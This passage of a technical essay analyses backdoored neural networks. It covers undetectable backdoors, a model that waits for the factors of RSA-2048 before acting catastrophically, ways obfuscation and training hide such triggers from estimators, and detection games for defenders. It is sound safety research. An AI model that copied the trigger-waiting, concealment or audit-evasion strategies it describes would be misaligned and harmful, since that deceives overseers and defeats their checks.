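Statistical undetectability helps estimation because the bound applies to anything the weights determine, including the true failure probability for a fixed D. If honest networks almost never exceed a threshold t, backdoored ones exceed it at most about 1 per cent of the time. The objection to estimators assumed that the two kinds of network fall on opposite sides of t, which is impossible here. Honest matrices of this shape almost certainly have vectors like z too, and the company's only advantage is that it knows one.

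Choudhary and colleagues study image classifiers already trained in the ordinary way. Their attacker adds random noise to some of the weights and hides a weak sparse signal in that noise. They prove that distinguishing the backdoored network from the original with only noise added is at least as hard as sparse PCA. They also prove that the noise alone changes none of the original network's classifications if its margins meet a certain condition.

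Eggen and colleagues object that the comparison is with a network that no training process would naturally produce. Choudhary and colleagues had anticipated this, and answer that a sound detector must pass any network that behaves cleanly, wherever its weights came from. This is true of a detector that has to work on arbitrary weights. But an auditor who knows that honest suppliers never add such noise can reject every network that contains it without rejecting any honest supplier's network. Similarly, the theorem constrains estimators that must be accurate for any weights, but not those that only have to be accurate for networks produced by ordinary training.

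The experiments also show a gap between the theorem and networks of realistic size. Choudhary and colleagues report that their backdoored classifiers lose 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points of accuracy. If noise alone does not change any classifications, a client who knew what accuracy to expect could detect the larger losses with an ordinary test set.

Eggen and colleagues plant backdoors along directions that training itself produced, without using the noisy reference. They only conjecture that these backdoors are undetectable. A detector would have to distinguish two distributions of trained weights. Nobody can write down either distribution, so nobody has been able to prove that distinguishing them is at least as hard as a known hard problem. There is still no proof that a backdoor can be undetectable in a network whose layers all come straight from ordinary training.

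### No circuit to count

The lattice signature gave an estimator a list of checks to count, but a network with backdoored Fourier features has no separate part that recognises triggers. The same m units that classify ordinary applications also reverse the answer on triggered ones, and each unit is unremarkable by itself. The backdoor is a relation among all the frequency vectors, whose inner products with ω are all close to half-integers.

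An estimator that treats the frequencies as independent will miss this relation. For an honestly sampled frequency vector, ⟨g, ω⟩ has about a 0.02 chance of falling within 0.01 of a half-integer. For 1,000 independent vectors, the chance that all of them do is 0.02¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁶⁹⁹. In the backdoored network, all of them do by design. An estimator cannot find the correlation efficiently by studying the network more closely, because doing so would solve CLWE.

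Given only ω, the estimator could confirm the relation by computing m inner products, which takes about as much work as running the network once. The company had ω when it drew the frequencies, but the bank cannot efficiently recover ω from the weights.

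## How often a backdoored network fails on ordinary inputs

An estimator that cannot find ω has to treat a network with backdoored Fourier features like a clean one. The resulting error depends on how much the backdoor adds to the failure probability. If anyone can draw inputs from D without the key, an undetectable backdoor can add almost nothing to the failure probability on D. The objection to estimators required a larger increase, enough to put clean and backdoored networks on opposite sides of a threshold t.

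### A test that needs one input

Suppose an auditor receives a network N and wants to know whether it has a backdoor. She draws one input x from D, runs N on it and passes the result to the catastrophe detector C. If C outputs 1, she answers "backdoored", and otherwise "clean". (To recognise a wrongly approved loan, C needs the application as well as the decision. The Alignment Research Center notes that C could receive both without any change to the problem.)

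This is a poor test, but it is efficient. Write p(N) for the failure probability of N on D, which is also the probability that the auditor answers "backdoored" when she receives N. If the network comes from honest training, she gives this answer with probability E[p(h)], where E is the average over the random numbers used in training. If it comes from the attacker's procedure, the probability is E[p(h*)]. White-box undetectability therefore requires that

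|E[p(h*)] − E[p(h)]| ≤ a negligible amount.

Suppose clean networks failed on one input in a million on average and backdoored ones on one in a thousand. The auditor would then answer "backdoored" about 0.1 percentage points more often for backdoored networks. If that difference persisted as the security parameter grew, her test would contradict the proof of undetectability.

Goldwasser and colleagues make a similar point about accuracy. If honest training produces accurate classifiers, an undetectable backdoor must leave the classifier accurate too, so the backdoored inputs "must have vanishing density" in D. Their paper does not extend this argument to catastrophe detectors or draw out the consequences for estimators. It also defines a weaker form of undetectability, called statistic-access, for an observer who sees only averages over D, such as the network's expected loss or its failure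 probability.

### Which distributions the bound covers

The bound holds for any distribution D that an efficient program can sample without the key. The bank's file of held-out applications qualifies, since the test needs only one of them. The output of a red team, a group that searches for inputs that cause failures, also qualifies. The Alignment Research Center treats a red team's strategy as a function from random noise to inputs, so the strategy defines a distribution over inputs. The team may study the weights first, because the auditor's test can include that step.

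The center also suggests widening D by adding noise to the training inputs. In the limit, D becomes uniform over all possible inputs, so every trigger has a positive probability. But a program can draw uniform inputs without the key, so an undetectable backdoor still adds only a negligible amount to the failure rate. The bound does not cover distributions that someone can describe but nobody can yet sample, or those that only the key-holder can sample.

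The bound applies to averages over training runs, but the bank has a single network. Suppose clean networks never fail on D and the gap between the averages is at most 2⁻¹²⁸. Then at most one backdoored network in 2⁶⁴ can have a failure probability above 2⁻⁶⁴, since otherwise the average would be too high. If clean networks sometimes fail, the auditor can estimate p(N) by running N on many inputs. The share of networks that fail on more than, say, 1 per cent of inputs must be about the same for both kinds, because otherwise her estimate would help her detect the backdoor.

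### Signature backdoors

The bound also holds for the signature backdoor, although that one is not white-box undetectable. The label that C gives can change only if the output changes, so for any D,

|p(h*) − p(h)| ≤ P[h*(x) ≠ h(x)], with x drawn at random from D.

The probability on the right is negligible on average over the choice of keys, because drawing an input from D would otherwise be a way to forge signatures.

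This bound compares the backdoored network with the company's original network, input by input. It also holds when C takes too long to run, because a forger would never have to run it. For the checksum backdoor, the probability on the right is at most 2⁻ⁿ on average over the secret string v, with no cryptographic assumption. The 2⁻ⁿ figure requires that D not depend on v, so it does not cover a red team that has read v out of the network.

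Clean and backdoored networks that use random Fourier features cannot be compared input by input, because the honest and dishonest procedures draw different frequencies. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* reports that even two clean networks with independent frequencies give unrelated answers on individual inputs. It therefore compares how often clean and backdoored networks give a positive answer, and finds no significant difference.

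The company turns x into x + ω, and it could have made x the same way from x − ω, so every input is a trigger for some other input. The triggers therefore don't form a separate set whose probability an estimator could measure. This doesn't affect the one-input test, which counts failures without needing to identify triggers.

### Ordinary use and the key-holder's inputs

Suppose the gap is at most 2⁻¹²⁸, as it is for a checksum with 128 secret bits, and the network answers 10¹⁵ independent queries from D. That is a million queries a second for about 32 years. The expected number of extra failures is at most

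10¹⁵ × 2⁻¹²⁸ ≈ 2⁻⁷⁸,

or about 3 × 10⁻²⁴. The chance of even one extra failure is no larger than this. At the same rate of use, the wait for the first one would be about 10²⁵ years.

Each customer gives the company an application that the bank would refuse, rather than one drawn from D, and the company runs Activate on it. With the signature backdoor, the network approves every modified application, so its failure probability on the key-holder's distribution is 1, although its weights are unchanged.

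*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor* measured the same contrast for Fourier features, using a small network with 64 inputs. The backdoored network was right on 68.8 per cent of ordinary inputs, and a clean one on 68.4 per cent. Adding the real key changed 86.9 per cent of the backdoored network's decisions. Keeping the inner products closer to half-integers raised this to between 99.8 and 99.9 per cent.

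An auditor who could sample from the key-holder's distribution would detect the signature backdoor almost every time with the one-input test. This is consistent with the proofs of undetectability, because she would need the key to draw the sample.

Even a tiny share of triggers causes more failures than all other inputs. If one query in a trillion comes from a customer of the company and contains a trigger, 10¹⁵ queries include about a thousand triggers, which cause about a thousand extra failures.

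The bank's log of past applications may help detect the Fourier backdoor too, since the undetectability guarantee covers only the network itself. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* points out that the company adds the same ω to every application, which could leave a pattern in the log.

### Absolute and relative accuracy

An estimator that doesn't account for backdoors and outputs the average failure probability of comparable clean networks will be nearly right about the average for backdoored ones. Its absolute error increases by at most the difference between the two averages, which is negligible.

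The same is true of an efficient estimator G that studies each network separately. Draw two inputs independently from D, run the network on both, and let c₁ and c₂ be the labels that C gives to the outputs. Each label is 1 with probability p, so for a fixed network and a fixed estimate G, the average of

(G − c₁)(G − c₂)

is (G − p)², the squared error of the estimate. An auditor can compute the product without the key. Its average must therefore be the same for clean and backdoored networks, up to a negligible difference, since otherwise she could use it to tell them apart. If G has a root-mean-square error of one in a million on clean networks, it has essentially the same error on undetectably backdoored ones.

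The objection's inequality, e₁ + e₂ ≥ 1 − (a negligible amount), still holds when clean networks have failure probabilities below t and backdoored networks have failure probabilities above it. But the average failure probabilities of the two kinds can then differ by at most a negligible amount. The estimator must still put one kind of network on the wrong side of t about as often as the objection claims, but its estimate can be close to the true value when it does.

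Relative accuracy, which concerns the ratio between the estimate and the truth, is out of reach. Suppose a clean network never fails on D and a backdoored one fails with probability 2⁻¹²⁸. An estimator that was always right to within a factor of two would return 0 for the clean network and at least 2⁻¹²⁹ for the other. Checking whether the answer was zero would then reveal the backdoor. So if the backdoor is white-box undetectable, no efficient estimator can be this accurate for both kinds of network. An average-case estimate somewhere between the two values would not separate them either. (The signature backdoor is easier, because an estimator can see the verification circuit and may be able to calculate how many strings it accepts.)

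This limits the value of comparing two networks. The Alignment Research Center's hope of distinguishing deceptive models from benign ones by their failure probabilities relies on deceptive models sometimes misclassifying a test as real use. A network with a backdoor that activates only on a cryptographic trigger almost never makes this error. An estimator could report a very low failure probability for both networks without giving the developers any reason to prefer one.

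The limit on how often a deceptive model can fail on ordinary inputs is much looser if the model doesn't use cryptography. The Alignment Research Center argues that training would remove frequent departures from good behaviour, but rare ones could remain. A model trained on a trillion inputs might fail on about one input in a trillion, or about a thousand times in 10¹⁵ queries. No cryptographic result prevents an estimator from distinguishing that rate from zero.

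### Failures that the detector misses

The bound covers only failures that C labels as catastrophes, but it does not require anyone to have a good C. If some efficient program could recognise a kind of harm, an efficient test that uses this program exists, even if nobody has written it. White-box undetectability therefore rules out a noticeable gap for that kind of harm too. The bound does not extend to harm that no efficient program can recognise without a secret.

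Such harm could happen on every ordinary input. Suppose the engineering assistant has to put a random serial number on each plan, and a dishonest developer replaces that number with an encrypted copy of the client's confidential data. Without the decryption key, nobody can efficiently distinguish the encrypted data from a random number, so C labels every plan harmless. The measured failure probability is the same as for a clean assistant, although this one leaks data every time. The developer would also have to hide the encryption step from anyone reading the weights, perhaps by obfuscation. A detector containing the decryption key would catch every leak, so the bound requires that C, like D, not depend on the attacker's secrets. A signature backdoor cannot leak data this way, because its outputs on ordinary inputs are identical to those of the original network.

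A detector that catches only some failures is less of a problem. The Alignment Research Center considers one that recognises a catastrophic action with only a low probability. If that probability is one in a thousand, the measured failure probability is a thousandth of the true one, but it can still be higher for a deceptive model than for a benign one. Frequent false alarms can hide this difference. If the detector wrongly flags one harmless output in a million, both models will appear to fail about that often, and real failures that are much rarer will be hard to notice.

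### How small the gap is for a particular network

"Negligible" describes how the failure rate behaves as the security parameter grows, and does not give a specific rate for the bank's network. Goldwasser and colleagues note that in practice an input must be longer than the security parameter, so a network that takes short inputs cannot have a large security parameter.

Calculating a numerical bound requires an estimate of how hard the particular cryptographic problem is to solve. By one common convention, 128-bit security means that an attack of T steps succeeds with probability at most about T/2¹²⁸. The one-input test consists of one draw from D, one run of the network and one run of C. If these take 10¹⁵ steps in total, the bound on the gap is about 3 × 10⁻²⁴. This is much weaker than 2⁻¹²⁸ but still allows only about three extra failures in a billion lifetimes of 10¹⁵ queries each.

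The statistically undetectable backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues has a much looser bound, ε, on a detector's advantage. So if honest training produces a classifier that tells cats from dogs with 99 per cent accuracy, the backdoored version must have an accuracy of at least 99 per cent minus ε. Since ε is roughly √(m/n) for n inputs compressed to m numbers, reducing it to 2⁻¹²⁸ would require n/m to be about 2²⁵⁶.

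| Basis of the bound | Largest gap it allows | Largest expected number of extra failures in 10¹⁵ queries |
|---|---|---|
| Checksum with 128 secret bits | 2⁻¹²⁸ | 3 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| 128-bit security, with a test of 10¹⁵ steps | 3 × 10⁻²⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Bogdanov and colleagues, a million inputs compressed to 100 numbers | about 1 per cent | 10¹³ |

The table omits the sparse PCA backdoor of Choudhary and colleagues because its proof does not establish how fast a detector's advantage shrinks. Their definition of a successful attack also allows accuracy on ordinary inputs to fall by a small constant.

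The figures in the table are upper limits, so a weak bound does not mean that the gap is large. A backdoor that is easy to detect may cause no extra failures on D. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* provides an example. Its networks have at most 128 inputs, and the paper states that nothing in its results shows such sizes to be secure. In the main experiment the key has ten non-zero entries out of 64, with only about 150 billion possible choices of position, so an auditor might find the key by trying them all. Finding it would prove that the backdoor exists, but the network would still be right on 68.8 per cent of ordinary inputs.

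### Clean networks that are unsafe themselves

The bound limits the difference between clean and backdoored networks, but both can still fail often. In the same experiment, both kinds made the wrong decision on about 31 per cent of ordinary inputs. If every wrong decision counted as a catastrophe, an accurate estimate would be about 0.31 for either network, and the bank should reject both.

Clean networks can also be easy to manipulate. Adding a random vector in place of the key changed 48.9 per cent of the backdoored network's decisions. The paper takes this as a sign that the backdoor responds only to its own key, since chance would produce the same rate. But it also means that an applicant can often change a decision without the key. If each attempt worked independently with this probability, ten attempts would all fail only about once in 800 cases. Anyone can draw random vectors, so by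 the one-input argument a clean network of secure size must be about as easy to manipulate in this way as a backdoored one.

This fits Bogdanov and colleagues' observation that the Fourier key gives its holder no advantage. A bank worried about manipulated applications could therefore learn a lot by adding random vectors to its own test cases and counting how many decisions change.

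## A trigger nobody can produce yet: the factors of RSA-2048

In the backdoors described so far, somebody holds a key and can make triggers. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, proposed a case in which nobody can make the trigger yet, including the model that responds to it. The model picks a cryptographic puzzle, such as finding the two prime factors of a published number called RSA-2048. It behaves well until an input contains the solution, and then it acts catastrophically. Even a red team that fully understood this plan could not produce a failing input without factoring the number. If someone publishes the factors, the model can check them with a single multiplication.

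The bound on hidden failures covers only distributions that an efficient program can sample without the key. Until someone factors RSA-2048, no such program can produce the factors with more than a tiny probability.

### Whether the number is still unfactored

RSA-2048 is a number with 2,048 binary digits, or 617 decimal digits. It is one of a series of challenge numbers that the company RSA Security began publishing in 1991, each the product of two secret primes. Anyone can check a proposed factor by division, but finding one is hard, according to Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* The name also refers to RSA encryption with any key of that length, which helps to secure websites and financial services, according to Business Standard's *Explained*. A practical method for breaking such keys would also factor the challenge number.

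By early December 2026, nobody had publicly factored RSA-2048. Rumours spread in November that an AI laboratory had broken it, and Elon Musk repeated them, but Khaama Press' *Elon Musk Raises Fears of AI Breaking RSA-2048 Encryption* reported that no company or research team had demonstrated a break. Some people expected to find the attack in a paper that Anthropic released on 30 November. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026), that paper did not concern RSA.

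The largest number in the series with publicly known factors has 896 bits. Rzeczpospolita's *RSA-2048 złamane przez AI?* (2026) reports that Stephen Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, announced its factors in September 2026, after a computation that took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. The same month, Eric Lu of the company Cognition factored an 862-bit number at an estimated cost of $414,000. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026) notes that he used a known algorithm, the general number field sieve, on faster hardware. The usual formula for that algorithm's running time, which is only a rough guide, implies that factoring a 2,048-bit number would take about 35 billion times as much work as factoring an 896-bit one, or about a trillion GPU-years.

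A quantum computer might factor RSA-2048 much sooner. UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days* describes a preprint from the French company Alice & Bob, which estimates that 22,593 of its "cat qubits" could factor a 2,048-bit number in 3.14 days. No such machine exists, and the estimate assumes qubits that avoid one kind of error for 100 years, while the company has so far managed 44 minutes. It could be a long time before anyone can produce the trigger, but it is plausible that someone eventually will.

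### An accurate estimate that misses the danger

Write N for the number and p and q for its prime factors, with p the smaller. Both should be 1,024 bits long, since key generators normally choose primes of equal length. Suppose each input to the model M contains a block s of 1,024 bits, and M acts catastrophically exactly when s is p or q. If D fills the block with random bits, then

P[s is p or q] = 2/2¹⁰²⁴ = 2⁻¹⁰²³,

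or about 10⁻³⁰⁸. An estimator can calculate this without factoring anything. It only has to see that M divides N by s and checks for a remainder of zero, and to know that exactly two strings of this length pass.

A red team that guessed only 1,024-bit primes would be about 1,400 times as likely to succeed, which would raise the probability to about 10⁻³⁰⁵.

Both figures are accurate, but they become irrelevant once the factors are public, because anyone could then put the factors in a request and M would fail every time. The developers could also test M with a single run, but if M were already in use, it might process a news report containing the factors before the developers learned of them.

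### Describing an input instead of producing it

In ordinary adversarial training, an adversary searches for inputs on which the model fails, and the developers train the model to behave well on them. Christiano suggested relaxing the adversary's task so that it only has to describe a failing input, not produce one. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* calls such a description a pseudo-input. For this model, the pseudo-input could be "an input that contains the prime factors of RSA-2048".

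In the Alignment Research Center's version, the adversary adjusts a distribution D to raise the probability that the model M fails, while the developers adjust M to lower it. The Center adds that the adversary must be able to choose distributions that nobody can feasibly sample. This is because M might behave badly only when given the factors of RSA-2048, and developers should be able to train out that behaviour even if they can't factor the number.

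One such distribution, D*, consists of random 1,024-bit strings on the condition that they divide N. It contains only p and q, each with probability 1/2. The failure probability on D* is

P[C(M(s)) = 1 | s divides N] = P[C(M(s)) = 1 and s divides N] / P[s divides N].

Here s is uniformly random on both sides. For the model in the example, the numerator and denominator are both 2⁻¹⁰²³, so the model fails on D* with probability 1, even though it almost never fails on random strings.

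Christiano wanted models to be able to behave acceptably on every permitted pseudo-input without too much difficulty, and the adversary to be able to easily find one on which a bad model fails. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* gives an example that these conditions rule out, a distribution over inputs that would make the agent want to kill everyone. No model could be trained to pass this test, because the description already includes the failure.

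It also helps to know that the described input exists. A text whose SHA-512 hash is all zeros almost certainly exists, but nobody has proved it, so a model could be penalised for its response to an input that cannot exist. The factors of RSA-2048 (N) can be proved to exist without being found. If N were prime, dividing 2^(N−1) by N would leave a remainder of 1, so any other remainder proves that N is not prime.

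### When the check is readable

Suppose the weights of M contain a recognisable division step, followed by a branch that leads to the catastrophe if the remainder is zero. The definition of D* guarantees a remainder of zero, so an estimator can take the remainder to be zero, follow the branch and return a failure probability of 1 without knowing any digit of p. In personal notes titled *low vs high stakes alignment*, awestover makes the same point about a model that waits for the solution to a logic puzzle, arguing that developers can reasonably object to such a branch even if they can't solve the puzzle.

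The estimator does have to represent the condition in D* and the test in M as the same computation. In an example from the Alignment Research Center, one layer of a network computes a complicated yes-or-no function h(x), and the next layer computes h(x) again and checks that the two results agree. They always agree, but an estimator that models one layer at a time can fail to retain how the first result was computed, treat the two as independent coin tosses and return a probability of 1/2. The same mistake with RSA-2048 would be to treat the division test as independent of D* and return 2⁻¹⁰²³, when the true value is 1.

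Even a readable check does not always give an exact answer. Suppose M misbehaves on p exactly when p ends in 7. A prime this large can end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and the last digit of N rules out none of these, so a sensible estimate of the probability that M misbehaves on p is 1/4. An estimator that always returned the correct 0 or 1 would let us factor N. We could run it on a model that misbehaves on p exactly when p is below t, with t set each time to the middle of the range where p could lie. Each run would halve that range, so about 1,023 runs would reveal p.

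Estimating the failure probability on D* exactly is therefore infeasible if factoring is infeasible, even when the model's code is completely transparent. This hardly matters for a decision about safety, because a failure probability of 1/4 is reason enough to reject the model.

### When the check is hidden

Obfuscation is a much more serious obstacle. If factoring N is infeasible, indistinguishability obfuscation hides the difference between a program that never misbehaves and one, padded to the same size, that misbehaves only on p. The basic guarantee covers only programs that compute the same function, and these two differ on one input, but it extends to them by a general result that Elette Boyle, Kai-Min Chung and Rafael Pass published in 2014.

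Let p be the smaller prime factor of N, and let P_t be a program that misbehaves on input s exactly when s = p and s < t. If t is at most p, P_t never misbehaves, and its obfuscated form is indistinguishable from the harmless program's. If t is greater than p, its obfuscated form is indistinguishable from the dangerous program's.

Suppose an auditor has an efficient test that distinguishes the obfuscated harmless program from the obfuscated dangerous one. She picks a t, obfuscates P_t many times and runs her test on the results. She can tell whether t is greater than p from the share of programs that the test labels dangerous. Each round halves the range that could contain p, so after about 1,023 rounds she would find p and could factor N.

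On the input p, the harmless program's failure probability is 0 and the dangerous one's is 1. Since no efficient test can tell the two programs apart, the objection's inequality, e₁ + e₂ ≥ 1 − (a negligible amount), applies with the widest possible gap between the true values. Running the program on p would expose the gap, but nobody can draw p. An estimator could return 1/2 for every obfuscated program, but it would then treat all the harmless ones as dangerous.

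Strictly, the inequality concerns randomly generated numbers of growing size, and RSA-2048 is a single number. For this number, the argument still gives a way to turn a successful test into a factoring program. As before, a developer could also refuse any obfuscated network.

But a check may be hard to read even if no cryptography hides it. A capable language model could multiply the two numbers with its general arithmetic skill or a calculator, and so have no separate circuit for RSA-2048.

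### Finding the right description

Someone also has to think of D*. If N appears in the weights next to a division step, the adversary has an obvious place to start. But in general, it is hard to describe a complex distribution in which every sample is a realistic input, and harder to predict that a model will misbehave somewhere in that distribution without having an example. The center concedes that neither adding noise to the training inputs nor using a red team will catch every deceptive model, since a model may misbehave only on an input that the red team doesn't know about or can't construct.

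If the adversary fails to find D* and uses a broader distribution instead, training will probably leave the behaviour unchanged, because the RSA failure adds only 2⁻¹⁰²³ to the loss. Training often uses 32-bit arithmetic, which rounds a number that small to zero.

Training on the logarithm of the failure probability would fix the problem of scale, but only if M had no other way to fail. Suppose M also makes ordinary catastrophic mistakes on one input in a trillion. The RSA failure would account for about 10⁻²⁹⁶ of the total, and almost all of the training signal would come from the ordinary mistakes. The developers would see the failure probability fall while M's plan stayed the same.

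Training against an estimate also favours models whose failures the estimator misses. If the estimator detects a plain division step but misses a convoluted one, training can improve M's score by making the step convoluted. The estimator would have to be reliable on models that training had already pushed towards the failures it misses.

### A formal goal with fixed inputs

The adversary's distribution is a key part of the center's plan, but it does not appear in the plan's formal goal. That goal, the matching sampling principle, concerns a network's average output on uniformly random bit strings. The cases the center reports solving also use a distribution fixed in advance, such as normally distributed noise. Proving the principle would not by itself show that an estimator stays accurate when an adversary chooses the distribution.

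This gap matters even without cryptography. Suppose a system's sensors report four significant figures in real use, but the test inputs have only three. A backdoor that can trigger only when the fourth figure is non-zero has a failure probability of exactly zero on the test distribution, so even a perfect estimate of that probability would not reveal the backdoor.

The center's answer is to attach a generator to the network. A generator g turns random noise z into a structured input, such as a picture of an animal. One can then treat the generator, the model and the detector as a single network with uniformly random inputs:

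P[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D, equals P[C(M(g(z))) = 1], with z uniformly random.

This works for any D that has an efficient generator, though the developers still have to find a generator whose outputs resemble the inputs the model will receive. It does not work for D*, because a program that turned noise into p or q would factor RSA-2048. A generator with p stored in its weights would work, but nobody can build one yet.

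Another way to estimate the failure probability on D* is to estimate both parts of the ratio that defines it, which are probabilities over uniformly random strings. But both can be as small as 2⁻¹⁰²³. Sampling would then need about 10³⁰⁸ runs to see either event once, so a guarantee of doing as well as sampling helps very little here.

The adversary also cannot give the estimator a description of D as an extra input. The principle allows extra inputs, called contexts, but only requires accuracy on average over random ones. A context could be an arbitrary program whose structure nobody has explained to the estimator, and the center calls accuracy on every context "too much to ask for".

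There may still be an estimator that handles D* when the check is readable, but meeting the center's formal goal would not guarantee one.

### Knowing the inputs as well as the model does

The center hopes more broadly to understand the input distribution "as well as the AI system" does. If a model has reason to expect a particular opportunity, the estimate should account for that. The center's example is a model that picks a cryptographic puzzle because it thinks someone will probably solve it.

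Write F for the event that the factors reach M while it is in use. Then

P[catastrophe] = P[F] × P[catastrophe | F] + P[not F] × P[catastrophe | not F].

If the check is readable, the estimator can compute that P[catastrophe | F] is 1. If the model's own planning gives F a probability of, say, 30 per cent, the estimator can use that figure to produce an estimate of at least 0.3, without the developers having to forecast progress in factoring.

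It is difficult to get the 30 per cent estimate out of the model. The model may form it only once, while working out its plan, so tracking how a distribution of inputs passes through the layers may not reveal it. The task is then to extract a belief that the model has reason to conceal. The center recognises that this is closely related to an older problem it has worked on, *eliciting latent knowledge*, or getting a model to reveal what it knows.

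It is also unclear how much information a model's weights contain about events the model never represents. Suppose a model misbehaves when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind at once. As with the three one-in-a-million conditions, the failure probability depends heavily on how these properties are correlated. But here the correlation comes from what people write, and the weights may contain no information about it.

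The center's standard does not require an estimator to contain more information about such correlations than the model does. This is reasonable for a deceptive model, which would have little reason to wait for a signal it did not expect. But the standard does not help against the dishonest company in the bank example, which could use the factors of RSA-2048 as its trigger, keep its forecast of their publication to itself, and leave only the check in the weights.

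## Recognising a trigger when it arrives

If a request ever contains the factors of RSA-2048, whoever runs the model will have the trigger, and the task becomes runtime detection. Christiano and colleagues study this task for a defender who has the full network and can check each incoming request and hold back suspicious ones. This is enough against an attacker who can modify the network only once, because the defender can still act after the modification by checking requests.

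### The rules of the game

An attacker and a defender play a game over a fixed class of functions, each of which labels every n-bit input 0 or 1. The class might contain every network of a certain architecture. A number ε limits how much the attacker may change.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D over inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. Chance draws a trigger x* from D.
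3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the class. It must give a different label from f at x*, but may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs from D.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either f and a fresh random input from D, or f* and the trigger x*. The defender must decide which.

The defender can read the full description of the function, knows ε, and can run the function on further random inputs from D. Guessing wins half the time. The class is *ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ* if some detection method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

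In the bank example, f is an honest loan classifier. A random applicant pays the company, which must alter the classifier to reverse the decision on that application and hardly any others. The bank must then judge the application using only the altered classifier.

The signature backdoor does not fit these rules. If D consists of ordinary applications, a random draw almost never contains a valid signature, and if D consists of signed ones, the original and backdoored networks disagree far too often. In the game, the attacker tailors the network to one input, which changes the failure probability on D by at most ε.

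### Why chance must pick the trigger

If the attacker could choose x* freely, the defender would have no basis for recognising it as a trigger. The attacker could take any two functions that agree almost everywhere, call one f and the other f*, and choose as x* an input on which they disagree; the attack would be equally good with the names swapped.

The order of the moves matters too. Christiano and colleagues show this with a class of functions that each output 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. Suppose D is uniform and the attacker could see x* before choosing f. The attacker could then choose f to output 1 on x* and f* to output 1 on some other random input. These two functions differ on only two of the 2ⁿ inputs, one of which is x*, so f* obeys the rules as long as ε is at least 2/2ⁿ.

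In both cases the defender receives a function that outputs 1 at a single random input, along with an unrelated random input, so no method can tell the cases apart better than a coin toss. The attacker has cheated by starting from a function that already had a backdoor at x* and removing it.

The same class is easy to defend when the moves are in the proper order. The attacker must fix f before learning x*, so f almost certainly labels x* as 0. The only function in the class that labels x* differently is the one whose single 1 is at x*. The defender can therefore flag every input labelled 1, and will be wrong with probability only 2⁻ⁿ.

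### How confident a defender can be

Richer classes give the attacker more options. The *VC dimension* (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) measures how freely a class can label inputs. It is the largest number d such that functions in the class can label some set of d inputs in all 2^d possible ways. The class in the last example has d = 1, because its functions can give a single input either label, but none of them labels two inputs 1. Straight lines that divide a plane into two sides have d = 3, because they can label the corners of a triangle in all 8 ways, but cannot label any set of four points in all 16. For neural networks, the Alignment Research Center takes d to be roughly the number of parameters.

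Theorem 4.1 of Christiano and colleagues states that, if the defender has unlimited computing time, the best achievable confidence is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε)).

The symbol Θ means that the chance of failure is within constant factors of dε. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best defender's chance of failure lies between (d − 1)ε/2 and 15dε, as long as these bounds are below 1/2. A defender can therefore be almost certain of winning if and only if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

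The lower limit comes from a simple attack. The attacker takes d inputs that the class can label in every possible way and sets one aside. Under D, each of the other d − 1 inputs has probability ε, and the one set aside, which is always labelled 0, has the rest. The attacker labels the d − 1 inputs by coin tosses to get f, then flips the label of x* to get f*. Random labels are still random after one is flipped, so the defender learns nothing from the labels. The attack works whenever x* is one of the d − 1 inputs, which happens with probability (d − 1)ε, and the defender then wins only half the time.

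### Learning from small samples and voting

To win, the defender has to predict how f would have labelled the input x′. If the prediction differs from the suspect function's label, x′ is probably the trigger. The defender may not have f, but the suspect function agrees with f on all but a fraction ε of inputs. The defender therefore runs the suspect function on random inputs from D, trains a new function on the results, and applies the new function to x′.

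The sample size is a compromise. Given m − 1 labelled examples, a method by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth predicts the label of a new random example with an error rate of at most d/m, so larger samples give better predictions. But a larger sample is more likely to include an input on which f* differs from f, and even one wrong label could mislead the learner. Christiano and colleagues set m just above 1/(5ε), which keeps the chance of including such an input to at most one in five.

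An error rate of one in five is too high for a detector, so the defender repeats the procedure r times with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. Since the samples are independent, the chance that wrong labels affect a quarter or more of the votes is at most e^(−r/200), which the defender can make as small as it likes by increasing r. Voting does not remove the other source of error, because an x′ that is hard to predict can be hard every time. This error causes a false alarm with probability at most 2d/m and a missed trigger with probability at most 4d/m. Triggers come up half the time, so the average of these bounds is 3d/m, which is less than 15dε.

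Suppose d = 10⁶ and ε = 10⁻⁹. Then m is about 200 million and d/m is 0.5 per cent. The defender raises a false alarm at most 1 per cent of the time and misses the trigger at most 2 per cent of the time, so the overall failure chance is at most about 1.5 per cent. No defender could guarantee a failure chance below 0.05 per cent. With ε = 10⁻⁷, the upper bound on the failure chance exceeds 1 and is uninformative, while the lower bound rises to 5 per cent.

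In the first case, about 2,800 votes are enough to reduce the risk from wrong labels to below one in a million. These votes require some 560 billion runs of the suspect function, of which up to 560 would land on inputs where f* differs from f. A learner trained on all the runs at once would have to tolerate hundreds of wrong labels. If the defender splits the runs into 2,800 samples, about 82 per cent of the samples contain no wrong label.

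This detector would not help to measure the failure probability. Among a billion inputs from D, f* differs from f on at most one on average, but the detector could raise ten million false alarms. It can, however, make the whole system fail less often. If one request in a thousand contains a trigger and the detector stops 98 per cent of them, the backdoor causes a failure on one request in 50,000.

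The voting method comes from research on tampered training data. In *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) consider an adversary who replaces a fraction η of a training set to make the learner wrong about one chosen case. One of their examples is a loan applicant who alters the bank's data to get his own application approved. They prove that the best achievable error is proportional to dη. In the backdoor game, the defender creates the training set by running the suspect function, and any wrong labels from f* act as the tampered data.

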